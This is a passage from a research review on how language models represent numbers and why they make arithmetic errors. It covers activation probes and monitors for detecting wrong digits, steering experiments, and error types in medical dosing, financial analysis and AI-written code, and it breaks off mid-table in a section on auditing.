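For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best fit had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74. A negative R² means the formula did worse than a flat line at the average error rate. Accuracy fell as the number of carries increased, but errors didn't cluster where Φ was near a whole number.

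The errors had a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the right parity, so the model might write 4 instead of 8 but would rarely write 7. Of the nine possible wrong digits, four have the same parity as the right one, so random errors would keep the parity only 44.4% of the time. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Multiplication accuracy |
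|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models encode parity more robustly than the exact digit. Periodic features could produce this result, because a digit is determined by its parity and its remainder modulo 5. A model that kept the parity but lost the remainder would produce wrong digits with the right parity. However, a period-2 circle for the whole product wouldn't be enough, because it gives only the parity of the units digit, and the parity of the tens digit depends on the product's remainder modulo 20. The researchers analysed only the models' answers, so they can't say which encoding, if any, is responsible.

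They also can't fully explain why Llama and Gemma lack the effect. Gemma splits numbers into single digits as Qwen does, and separating Llama's digits with spaces didn't produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the two models may be too inaccurate to show it. But Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity.

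In the highest columns of the largest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one. This may be a sign of carry problems, although there were few such errors. So one model can make different kinds of error in different columns of the same answer. Bolton and colleagues found the parity pattern by looking at errors, so it explains them only after the fact. An auditor who used it to predict errors in Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size, would do no better than chance.

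### Badly encoded numbers

A model could also fail because it encodes one of the input numbers poorly. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of arithmetic errors involved a number that their sine-based probe couldn't read from the model's embeddings. In three OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the share was 21–41% for addition and 9–30% for subtraction. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it was 1–8% for addition and at most about 1% for subtraction.

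These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often misread numbers appear in all the sums, which we can estimate for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and of these only 4 lies in the range used for addition. About 0.4% of the addition pairs include a 4, but 4.6% of the addition errors involved a misread number, more than ten times the share expected by chance. Subtraction shows no such excess. About 0.6% of the pairs include 4, 977 or 999, compared with 0.4% of the errors.

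Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted each embedding until the probe decoded it correctly, which moved it closer to the wave pattern that the other numbers follow. The error rate on problems involving these four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

Identifying the faulty embeddings with the probe counts as a real prediction, because repairing them reduced errors. However, the experiment was very small, and most errors remained after the repair. The method can't be used on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings don't follow the wave pattern.

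The encoding of the answer matters as well. Štefánik and colleagues found that their probes were much better at reading the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B's activations when the model went on to answer correctly. They also moved the activations of three models towards the wave pattern for the right answer on multiplication and division problems that each model had got wrong. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. But they had to know the right answer to choose the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that making the waves more regular would correct an error by itself.

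## Can a monitor of the model's activations catch a wrong number?

Language models get most risky sums right, so an auditor who knows which sums are risky still has to find the errors among them. A monitor could look for these errors by reading the model's activations while the model writes. The activations sometimes contain the right digit when the model writes a wrong one, and a probe might detect the mismatch. In tests on open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, probes detected wrong numbers better than chance, and much better than chance on simple sums. Probes are less useful when errors are rare, because their false alarms far outnumber the errors they catch.

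### Two kinds of monitor

Researchers have built two kinds of monitor. One uses a *correctness probe*, trained on activations labelled right or wrong, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The other uses a *value probe*, trained to predict the true answer from the activations, and raises an alarm if the model writes a different number. If a model writes 62 for 47 + 25, a correctness probe should output "wrong" and a value probe should output 72.

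A value probe can flag a wrong number and supply a replacement, but only if the activations contain the right answer. Its overall accuracy can mislead, because just before a model writes a digit, the model's activations strongly reflect that digit. If the model is right 86% of the time, a probe that copied the model's choice would score 86% and never catch an error. The relevant measure is the probe's accuracy on answers the model got wrong.

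### Errors in three-digit sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested both designs on Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so they read the activation at the equals sign, just before the hundreds digit. Checking that digit is enough here, because it was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors Gemma made on 319,972 such sums.

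The researchers trained and tested their probes on 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered wrongly. In the last few layers, their circular probe, which reads a digit from its angle on a circle, found the true hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, about as often as more flexible probes with many more parameters. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have scored about 50%. A probe that read the digit from its position along a straight line did poorly at every layer.

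A value probe might succeed by doing the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 that read the digits of the two inputs with 88–100% accuracy. Probes for the sum worked only in much later layers, so they seem to depend on computation the model does between those layers. The researchers think the later activations hold partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines.

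To detect errors, they compared a probe's reading of the true digit with another probe's reading of the digit that Gemma was about to write. They also trained a correctness probe. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, and Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results. The researchers then tried the detectors on word problems that Gemma solved in written steps:

| Task | Training data for the detector | Accuracy |
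|---|---|---|
| Bare sums | Bare sums | Up to about 95% |
| Steps written as equations | Similar steps | 80–90% |
| Steps written as equations | Bare sums | About 85% |
| Steps in free-form text | Bare sums with up to five digits | 72% |

About half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. The 72% is for the best detector at its best layer, so it is a slightly high estimate.

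The circular probe's accuracy fell the most in free-form text. It identified the true digit 49% of the time, compared with 69% for a small neural network probe. Matching the probe to the shape of the encoding worked well on bare sums but did not help it transfer to free-form text.

Sun and colleagues also used a detector to decide when Gemma should redo a step. Among 685 steps written as equations, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flag, they added a message that the step looked suspicious and had Gemma try again. This corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right answers unchanged. A calculator would correct far more of the flagged errors.

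### Checking a digit against the column sum and the carry

Wen and colleagues designed a more structured check for Qwen3-4B. In column addition, each digit of the answer is the last digit of the column's own sum plus the carry. The check uses this rule on every digit that the model is about to write:

1. A probe reads the last digit of the column's sum from the final-layer activation.
2. Another probe reads the carry potential, the value of everything to the right of the column, from the same activation.
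3. The check lists the plausible carries. These are the whole-number parts of all values within a chosen tolerance of the carry-potential reading.
4. It adds each plausible carry to the column digit and keeps the last digit of the result. If the model's digit matches any of these, the check accepts it.
5. If none match, the check replaces the model's digit. The new digit is the last digit of the column digit plus the whole-number part of the carry-potential reading.

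In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the carry potential is 1.51. Suppose the probes read both correctly and the tolerance is 0.1. Every value from 1.41 to 1.61 gives a carry of 1, so the check accepts a 6 and would change a 7 to a 6. If the reading were 1.95, the range would be 1.85 to 2.05, so the carry could be 1 or 2 and the check would accept either a 6 or a 7.

The researchers trained the probes on sums of three ten-digit numbers and tested the check on 1,000 others. They compared it with a plain value probe that reads the true digit and always overrides the model:

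| Method | Digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86.26% | – | – | 28.1% |
| Check, no tolerance | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% | 23.2% |
| Check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% | 32.4% |
| Plain value probe | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% | 30.0% |

Without a tolerance, the check corrects more wrong digits but also changes more correct digits to wrong ones. The share of correct digits rises slightly, but fewer whole answers are correct, because a single bad change makes an entire ten- or eleven-digit answer wrong.

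The tolerance protects correct digits but can also let errors through. According to the noise model, errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, which is where the check accepts two different digits. The carry probe also reads the same activation that produced the model's error, so it may repeat the mistake. When Wen and colleagues gave the true carry to a version of the check without a tolerance, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they gave it the true column sum instead, so reading the carry is the main difficulty. At the fifth digit of the answer, the check corrected only 96 of 657 off-by-one errors.

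A probe's overall accuracy can be misleading. A probe similar to the plain value probe read the true digit 94.85% of the time on a mixture of right and wrong answers, but when the model was wrong, the plain value probe found the right digit less than a third of the time.

The check is not consistently better than the plain probe. When Qwen3-8B added three twelve-digit numbers, the plain probe raised the share of fully correct answers from 56.3% to 64.4%, while the check with a tolerance of 0.1 raised it to 57.1%. The plain probe also did slightly better in Gemma 3 4B. Wen and colleagues present the check mainly as evidence that the model retains correct information after an error, not as the best way to fix errors.

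They also trained a correctness probe for Qwen3-4B, which was 82.41% accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong digits. They think it did worse than their other probes because the model has no distinct signal for an error. Right digits shade into wrong ones as the carry potential approaches a boundary.

### Is the right result there to read?

Štefánik and colleagues measured how often probes could read the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B's activations for all four basic arithmetic operations. They trained a probe at each layer to read the correct result and counted a success if any of the probes found it.

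| Operation | Llama's accuracy | Readable when the answer is wrong | Not readable when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | – | 1.4% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

The multiplication results are discouraging for a monitor. Llama would get 960 of 10,000 products wrong, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever no layer's probe could find the number Llama wrote would flag about 2,360 correct answers. For about three-quarters of the wrong products, no probe could find the correct result.

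Division looks much better, since the probe on at least one layer nearly always found the right result, even though Llama rarely wrote it. But someone using the monitor couldn't tell in advance which layer's probe to trust. The probes were also trained on true quotients, so they may have done part of the division themselves.

### When errors are rare

Most of these tests use data in which wrong answers are common. A model that handles payments or prescriptions should make few errors, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false.

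As an illustration, suppose a model writes 10,000 numbers and 1% of them are wrong. A correctness probe is 82.4% accurate on both right and wrong numbers:

| | Wrong numbers | Right numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 82 | 1,742 |
| No alarm | 18 | 8,158 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The probe catches 82 errors and raises about 1,740 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 marks a real error. The 1% error rate is invented, and the example assumes that Wen and colleagues' average accuracy applies equally to right and wrong numbers.

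A more accurate probe has the same problem. Gemma 2 2B got 1.04% of its three-digit sums wrong, and Sun and colleagues' best detector in their standard setup was 95.4% accurate. If it were that accurate on both right and wrong answers, the detector would catch 99 of the 104 errors in 10,000 sums and raise about 455 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real.

Such a monitor can still be worth having if its alarms are quick to check. In the 1% example, the 1,824 numbers that the probe flagged would include 82 errors, compared with about 18 in the same number chosen at random. A program could recalculate all the flagged numbers almost instantly, but a pharmacist who had to look up each one might soon start ignoring the alarms.

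Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that AUROC measures only this ranking. A monitor's practical value also depends on the threshold, the accuracy of its probabilities, and the resources needed to read the activations.

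Rare errors are a bigger problem for a monitor that changes answers automatically. With a tolerance of 0.1, Wen and colleagues' check corrects 30.46% of wrong digits and spoils 1.87% of right ones. The balance between these depends on how many digits are wrong to begin with:

| | Wrong digits per 10,000 | Corrected | Right digits spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in Qwen3-4B's test | 1,374 | 419 | 161 |
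| Error rate of 1% | 100 | 30 | 185 |

At a 1% error rate, the check would lower accuracy from 99.0% to about 97.5%. With these correction rates, it fixes more digits than it spoils only if more than about 5.8% of digits are wrong. The calculation assumes that the rates measured on long sums also apply to easier ones. Easier sums may have fewer ambiguous carries, so the check might spoil fewer digits, but someone would have to measure this before using the check.

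### Steering towards the right answer

After detecting an error, researchers can replace the number or try *steering*, which means changing the activations so that the model writes the right one. Štefánik and colleagues repaired some multiplication and division errors this way. They blended the model's activation with an artificial one that their probe decoded as the true answer. This method requires the true answer in advance, and a monitor that already had it could output it without steering.

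They also tried a repair that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For multiplication and division separately, they found the three layers of Llama 3.2 3B where a correct result most often became unreadable, and deleted one of them at a time. For multiplication, deleting layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but the other two deletions didn't help. For division, all three deletions reduced errors, by 27–64%. They warn that the method may not apply widely.

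Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method that steers only when there is good evidence that it helps. A linear probe estimates the model's error from an activation *h* as *w*·*h*, where *w* is the probe's list of weights. If the estimate is at or below a threshold α, the method leaves the activation alone. If it is higher, the method adds

*v* = ((α − *w*·*h*)/|*w*|²) *w*

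which is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to α. Activations with a higher estimated error therefore get a larger push.

The researchers choose α by trying ten values on a separate set of questions with known answers. They accept a value only if it improves accuracy by more than chance could plausibly explain, and if none does, they don't steer. With *N* questions and their 99% confidence requirement, accuracy has to rise by more than √(ln 2000/(2*N*)), which is 6.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

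This requirement makes the method cautious but hard to use on an accurate model. If a model is already right 99% of the time, its accuracy can't rise by more than one percentage point. Under the formula, more than 38,000 questions would then be needed before any steering was allowed. The confidence also applies to average accuracy on a task, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular correction is right.

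Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice questions, but not on arithmetic. The method worked best on simple tasks such as detecting spam, where it achieved up to 87% of the possible improvement in accuracy. On two sets of harder exam questions, it made no difference in 19 of 24 tests, helped in three and made results slightly worse in two.

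Larger models don't necessarily respond better to steering. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while calculating a determinant, did everything else correctly and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers looked for the layers that set the sign in two tasks, determinants and integration by parts, and usually found them in the last quarter of the network.

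The researchers then subtracted a single direction, representing the choice of sign, from the model's activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, this corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integrals held back for testing. In Phi-4, it corrected almost none, although the sign is decided equally late. Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers and favours the chosen sign much more strongly than Llama does.

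Even in Llama, the same change also turned correct minus signs into errors. It pushes the model from minus towards plus whether or not the minus is wrong, so using it would require a reliable monitor to detect wrong minus signs. The same layers write both wrong and correct signs, so activity in them does not by itself indicate an error.

Two studies of medical text suggest that better detection alone wouldn't be enough to correct a model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes recognised descriptions of medical hazards with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering method corrected 19 of the hazards the model had missed, but it left 76% of them uncorrected and disrupted four correct detections. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, no steering method reliably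 improved accuracy, and one lowered it by 12.1 percentage points. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in further tests, so it affected the models' output without reliably making it more accurate. Neither study tested dose calculations.

### Monitors on real documents

An auditor's monitor would have to work on invoices and clinical notes. Sun and colleagues trained their detectors on bare sums, and the detectors were already less accurate on free-form reasoning.

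Štefánik and colleagues' probes transferred better when trained on ordinary text, but most of the passages were maths problems and other questions that require reasoning about numbers. About 100,000 were medical, but these came from lists of diagnostic codes and classifications, not prescriptions. The probes also read numbers already in the text, which is easier than telling whether a number the model is about to write is correct.

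*Confidently Wrong* (2026) provides a more direct test. It trained probes to detect when Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrongly answered questions about companies' financial reports. It then compared the probes with signals from the models' outputs, which don't require access to activations.

The probes were most useful when a model was confident but wrong. In 38–53% of these cases, the model had found all the right figures but still gave a wrong value. On these computation errors, the probes scored 0.70–0.74, depending on the model, while a combination of output signals scored 0.50–0.56, close to guessing. The probes also had a large advantage on sign errors and a smaller one when the model had selected the wrong figures.

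When the models were unsure, the output signals did nearly as well as the probes. For Llama and Gemma, the probes' lead over the combined output signals was only 0.02, which could be due to chance.

These results suggest that activations contain some information about calculation errors that the output doesn't, even in realistic documents. But a score of 0.74 is too low for a monitor to work alone. If risk scores for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor that caught half of the errors would also flag about 18% of the right answers. The probes also had no consistent advantage on errors of scale, which can be among the most expensive mistakes in a financial document.

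## What causes numeric errors in finance, dosing and code?

A model can do all its arithmetic correctly and still write a wrong number, for example by multiplying a dose by a weight from an old hospital record. Circular and helical encodings are mainly relevant to errors that a model makes while calculating, so their value to an auditor depends on how common those errors are. Researchers have classified errors most carefully in medical calculation, where arithmetic mistakes are a minority of the total and running code removes most of them.

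Two simple cases show the main types of error. A child who weighs 20 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 300 mg per dose. A company with net income of $36 million and revenue of $480 million has a profit margin of 7.5%.

| Type of error | Dose | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a number | Uses a weight of 16 kg from an earlier visit: 240 mg | Uses last year's revenue, $450 million: 8% |
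| Choosing the wrong formula | Treats 15 mg/kg as a day's total and splits it into three doses: 100 mg | Divides by total assets of $600 million: 6% |
| Confusing units or scale | Reads 44 pounds as 44 kg: 660 mg | Divides 36,000 (in thousands) by 480 (in millions): 7,500% |
| Calculating wrongly | Writes 15 × 20 = 290 | Writes 36 ÷ 480 = 0.085: 8.5% |
| Rounding | Rounds 12.5 mL of a 24 mg/mL liquid to 13 mL: 312 mg | Rounds 7.5% to 8% |
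| Copying wrongly | Calculates 300 mg but writes 30 mg | Calculates 7.5% but writes 5.7% |

Researchers often can't tell what caused a numeric error from the final answer alone. An incorrect margin of 8% could come from using the wrong year's revenue or from rounding, so they need to see the model's working.

### Medical calculations

Much of the medical evidence comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test released in 2024. For each question, a model gets a patient's notes and has to work out the result of one of 55 medical calculators, such as an estimate of kidney function. This requires finding the right values in the notes, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic. For most formulas, an answer within 5% of the reference answer counts as correct.

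Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed faulty cases from the benchmark and kept 940. They then had a language model label every error in each wrong answer. Their most detailed breakdown covers Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which researchers have studied number circles most closely. They tested it with written working alone, with the ability to run code, with a system that looks up the formula, and with both aids. One answer can contain several errors, and the table combines some of their categories:

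| Type of error | Written working only | Code | Formula lookup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or adjustment for age, sex, etc. | 905 | 869 | 255 | 213 |
| Missing, misread or misinterpreted information | 914 | 1,164 | 593 | 591 |
| Units | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |
| Total | 2,460 | 2,322 | 1,308 | 983 |

When the model only writes out its working, 17% of its errors are in arithmetic. Running code removes most of these but hardly changes the total number of errors, because the model still uses wrong formulas and makes more mistakes with the information in the notes. Looking up the formula nearly halves the total. Accuracy was 64.7% with both code and the lookup, 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the lookup.

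These shares are approximate because the labelling model agreed with medical experts on arithmetic errors only 74% of the time. Non-experts agreed with the experts 96% of the time. The arithmetic category also includes repeated or omitted terms and operations in the wrong order. A model can make these mistakes when it writes code, which may be why some arithmetic errors remain when a computer does the calculation.

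*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) tested the effect of the formula more directly by adding it to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with web search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong in its best run. If GPT-5.2-Thinking could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be at least 94.7%.

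From these comparisons, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5–13 to arithmetic and 3–5 to extracting values from the notes. The arithmetic figure may be too high, because it comes from the gap between mid-range models and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may also be better at reading the notes, and the mid-range models could already run Python.

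The benchmark's own answers are another source of apparent errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or can't be calculated from the notes. GPT-4 had extracted the values for these answers and ordinary programs had done the arithmetic, so the mistakes were of the same kinds that models make when they have tools. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a program counted part of a coma score twice.

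Ye and colleagues produced new answers, mostly by having five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro work independently and keeping the results on which they agreed. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases, and their results matched the new answers 74% of the time and the original ones 20%. In February 2026, four leading models with search and code scored 62.5–69.4% against the original answers and 16–23 points higher against the new ones, so much of the apparent model error came from mistakes in the answer key.

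### Drug doses

Dosing is also difficult because experts don't always agree on the rule. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots in June 2024 for the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetics in ten cases. ChatGPT's answer was too high in nine cases under the researchers' strict rules, which cap the weight used at 70 kg and lower the dose for conditions such as heart failure. It was too high in four under the simpler rule of multiplying the patient's actual weight by the drug's limit per kilogram. The models are now out of date, but the results show how much an error rate can depend on the rule.

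The more recent *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots don't apply one rule consistently. Between July and September 2025, six investigators described three patients with failing kidneys to the free versions of six chatbots. Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times. In the most extreme case, the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest. On average, the highest dose exceeded the lowest by 50% for OpenEvidence, a tool built on medical literature, and by 469% for ChatGPT. The chatbots made only occasional arithmetic mistakes, so most of the variation probably came from their choice of regimen.

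One answer contained both kinds of mistake. For a child weighing 10 kg, Claude recommended 320–400 mg of an antibiotic per day and said that this was 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct 1.3–1.7. The dose was also less than half of the 80–120 mg per kilogram per day that the researchers took from the literature. Using a calculator would have corrected the conversion, but the recommended dose would still have been too low.

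A model that can calculate a dose may still fail to notice a wrong one. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested four systems, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 60 children's prescriptions, some of which had the wrong dose or drug. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. GPT-4o scored 76.7% in English, although an earlier study had reported 100% for the same model on children's dosing tasks.

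### Financial documents

The share of errors due to arithmetic is harder to establish in finance, because benchmarks define calculation errors differently. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) includes mistakes in unit conversion, percentage format and sign. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on company filings with the US securities regulator, puts unit errors in a separate category but groups wrong formulas with wrong arithmetic. *FinAuditing* (2025) separates extracting the wrong value from calculating incorrectly. The percentage of calculation errors in one benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with the percentage in another.

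In *FinanceReasoning*, formula errors rise most as problems get harder, while errors in extracting numbers stay rare at every difficulty level. *FinChain* (2025) examined answers from six models to the same 200 financial questions. The stronger models failed mainly through wrong arithmetic or wrong formulas, while the weaker ones also invented steps and broke the required format. Unit or precision errors affected 1.5–6.0% of questions, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, so it gave a rebate of $355.25 instead of about $356.27.

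Answering questions about real filings also requires finding the right figures. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that search filings and answer questions about them. The system made about 26 errors on one benchmark, of which about four (15%) were errors of numerical precision. The comparison systems made more errors overall but none of this type. The paper concludes that precision becomes the main remaining problem once search and comprehension improve. But four errors is a very small sample, and each wrong answer received only one main label, so if a comparison system picked the wrong figure and also rounded it badly, the rounding error might not have been counted.

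Arithmetic errors could matter more for small models without tools. In the tests of error probes on company reports, up to about half of the confident wrong answers used all the right figures, though some may have come from wrong formulas rather than bad arithmetic.

### Programs written by AI

When a model writes a program, the computer does the arithmetic, so a wrong number usually comes from the instructions:

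- **Off by one:** A loop meant to add up 12 monthly payments stops after 11.
- **Dates and time zones:** A program records a sale at 01:00 on 1 January in London, and the New York office counts it in the wrong year.
- **Units:** A function expects a delay in milliseconds and receives it in seconds.
- **Floating point:** Computers store most decimal fractions approximately. In many languages 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a test of whether the two are equal fails.

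*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected faults from project histories, conversations with AI systems and interviews with developers. About a quarter were build failures or errors that a code checker can detect. In another 32 cases, roughly 4% of the total, the program called the right function with the wrong parameters. In one of these, the wrong parameter was the numeric code for a keyboard key. The researchers think such errors may arise when a model confuses the conventions of similar libraries, which is not an arithmetic mistake.

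Automatic checkers find only some kinds of error. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) used one on Java programs and found that control-flow mistakes, such as faulty conditions, made up 48% of the bugs in code by GPT-4o, an older model. But this kind of checker can't detect that a tax rate written as 16% should be 19%.

Some numeric faults also depend on the data. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers overflow, where a result is too large for its number type, and wrong assumptions about the input format. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) discusses *cancellation*, a loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Code with such a fault can look harmless, so a reviewer has to consider which values it will receive.

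The model's own arithmetic matters more when it predicts a program's output without running the program. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorted the mistakes models make in this task into nine groups, including wrong arithmetic, misread inputs and miscounted lists, which often lead to off-by-one errors. Running the program avoids these mistakes.

### Written working and tools

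Most experiments on number circles required the model to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A current model asked for 15 × 23 can write 15 × 20 = 300, then 15 × 3 = 45, then 300 + 45 = 345. Each step is easier than the whole problem, but the model still produces each token in a single forward pass, so circles could contribute to every step. If the model writes a program to do the multiplication, it only has to choose the operation and copy 15 and 23 correctly.

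*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this division of labour. GPT-5.5 wrote one program for each of the 55 calculators in a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for the task extracted the values from each patient's notes, and the program calculated the result. Accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for a trained Qwen3-8B that wrote the answer itself.

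Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from extracting the wrong information. In one case, Qwen3-8B didn't infer that a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had high cholesterol, so the patient's heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. The other 66 came from faults in the programs' rules, rounding, unit conventions, date handling or answer format.

One of these programs converted doses between steroids. It searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", matched the first inside the second, and treated the patient's hydrocortisone as cortisone. It converted 162.935 mg to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of the benchmark's 6.029 mg. The arithmetic was correct, but the program would make the same mistake for every patient taking hydrocortisone.

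Even the benchmark's answer seems to contain a small error. By the usual rule, 20 mg of hydrocortisone is equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, so the converted dose should be 6.110 mg. Cutting the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 before multiplying gives 6.029 mg. The difference is 1.3%, within the 5% tolerance. Krohn-Grimberghe's audit lists intermediate rounding in the steroid calculator among the faults in the benchmark's code.

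Programs that people have already checked may work better than ones a model writes as it goes. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that Goodell and colleagues gave models dedicated medical calculators. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for systems based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT. Looking up formulas or running general-purpose code helped less.

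### Answering correctly every time

A model with a high average score can still give different answers to the same question on different attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row, averaged 85.8%.

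If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a run would be right 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions where its answers varied between tries. Asking again can expose inconsistent answers, but not a mistake the model repeats every time.

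On mathematical and rule-following questions, consistency often depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. The table shows the score for 16 right answers in a row on these questions, with the average number of reasoning tokens across the whole test in brackets. Companies count these tokens differently.

| Model | Highest effort tested | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% (204) | 57.2% (14) |
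| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% (6,616) | 55.1% (29) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% (9,852) | 95.8% (787) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% (382) | 91.7% (65) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0% (1,838) | 47.8% (0) |

Running Gemini 4 Argon at low effort comes closest to the conditions in the circle experiments, although the model can still work through steps in its visible answer. Even the newest models can therefore be unreliable when they reason very little.

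The test provides less evidence about arithmetic than these figures suggest, because only three of the 40 groups in this category cover general arithmetic and none of the groups on dates passed the quality checks. On the three arithmetic groups, more effort raised the score by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

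The study provides evidence of copying errors. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of these involved the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model reached the right result but then wrote a different final answer.

### Which errors could circles help explain?

Number encodings bear most directly on arithmetic that the model does itself. For the other types, the link is weak or untested:

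| Type of error | Do circles or helices bear on it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a number | Rarely | A model can encode the wrong patient's weight as accurately as the right one. A badly encoded number is a possible exception. |
| Choosing the wrong formula | No | The error lies in the choice of operation or rule, not in how the model represents the numbers. |
| Confusing units or scale | Mostly no | The encoding of 44 doesn't settle whether it means pounds or kilograms. Converting between them without a tool is arithmetic. |
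| Calculating wrongly | Yes, if the model does the sum | Circles contribute to some sums in a single pass, and could do so in each written step. A calculator or program bypasses them. |
| Rounding | Possibly | The model needs the digits to round a number, but the choice of rounding rule is separate. |
| Copying wrongly | Possibly | Attention carries number encodings between tokens, but the studies of copying errors didn't examine activations. |

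## Could an auditor rely on these mechanisms?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to work out children's drug doses, and an auditor has to approve it. The auditor might vouch for a single answer, for a class of inputs (such as every child under 40 kg) or for the model's method. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough | What circular encodings supply so far |
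|---|---|---|
| This answer is right | An independent calculation from the right inputs | Probes that catch some errors but raise many false alarms |
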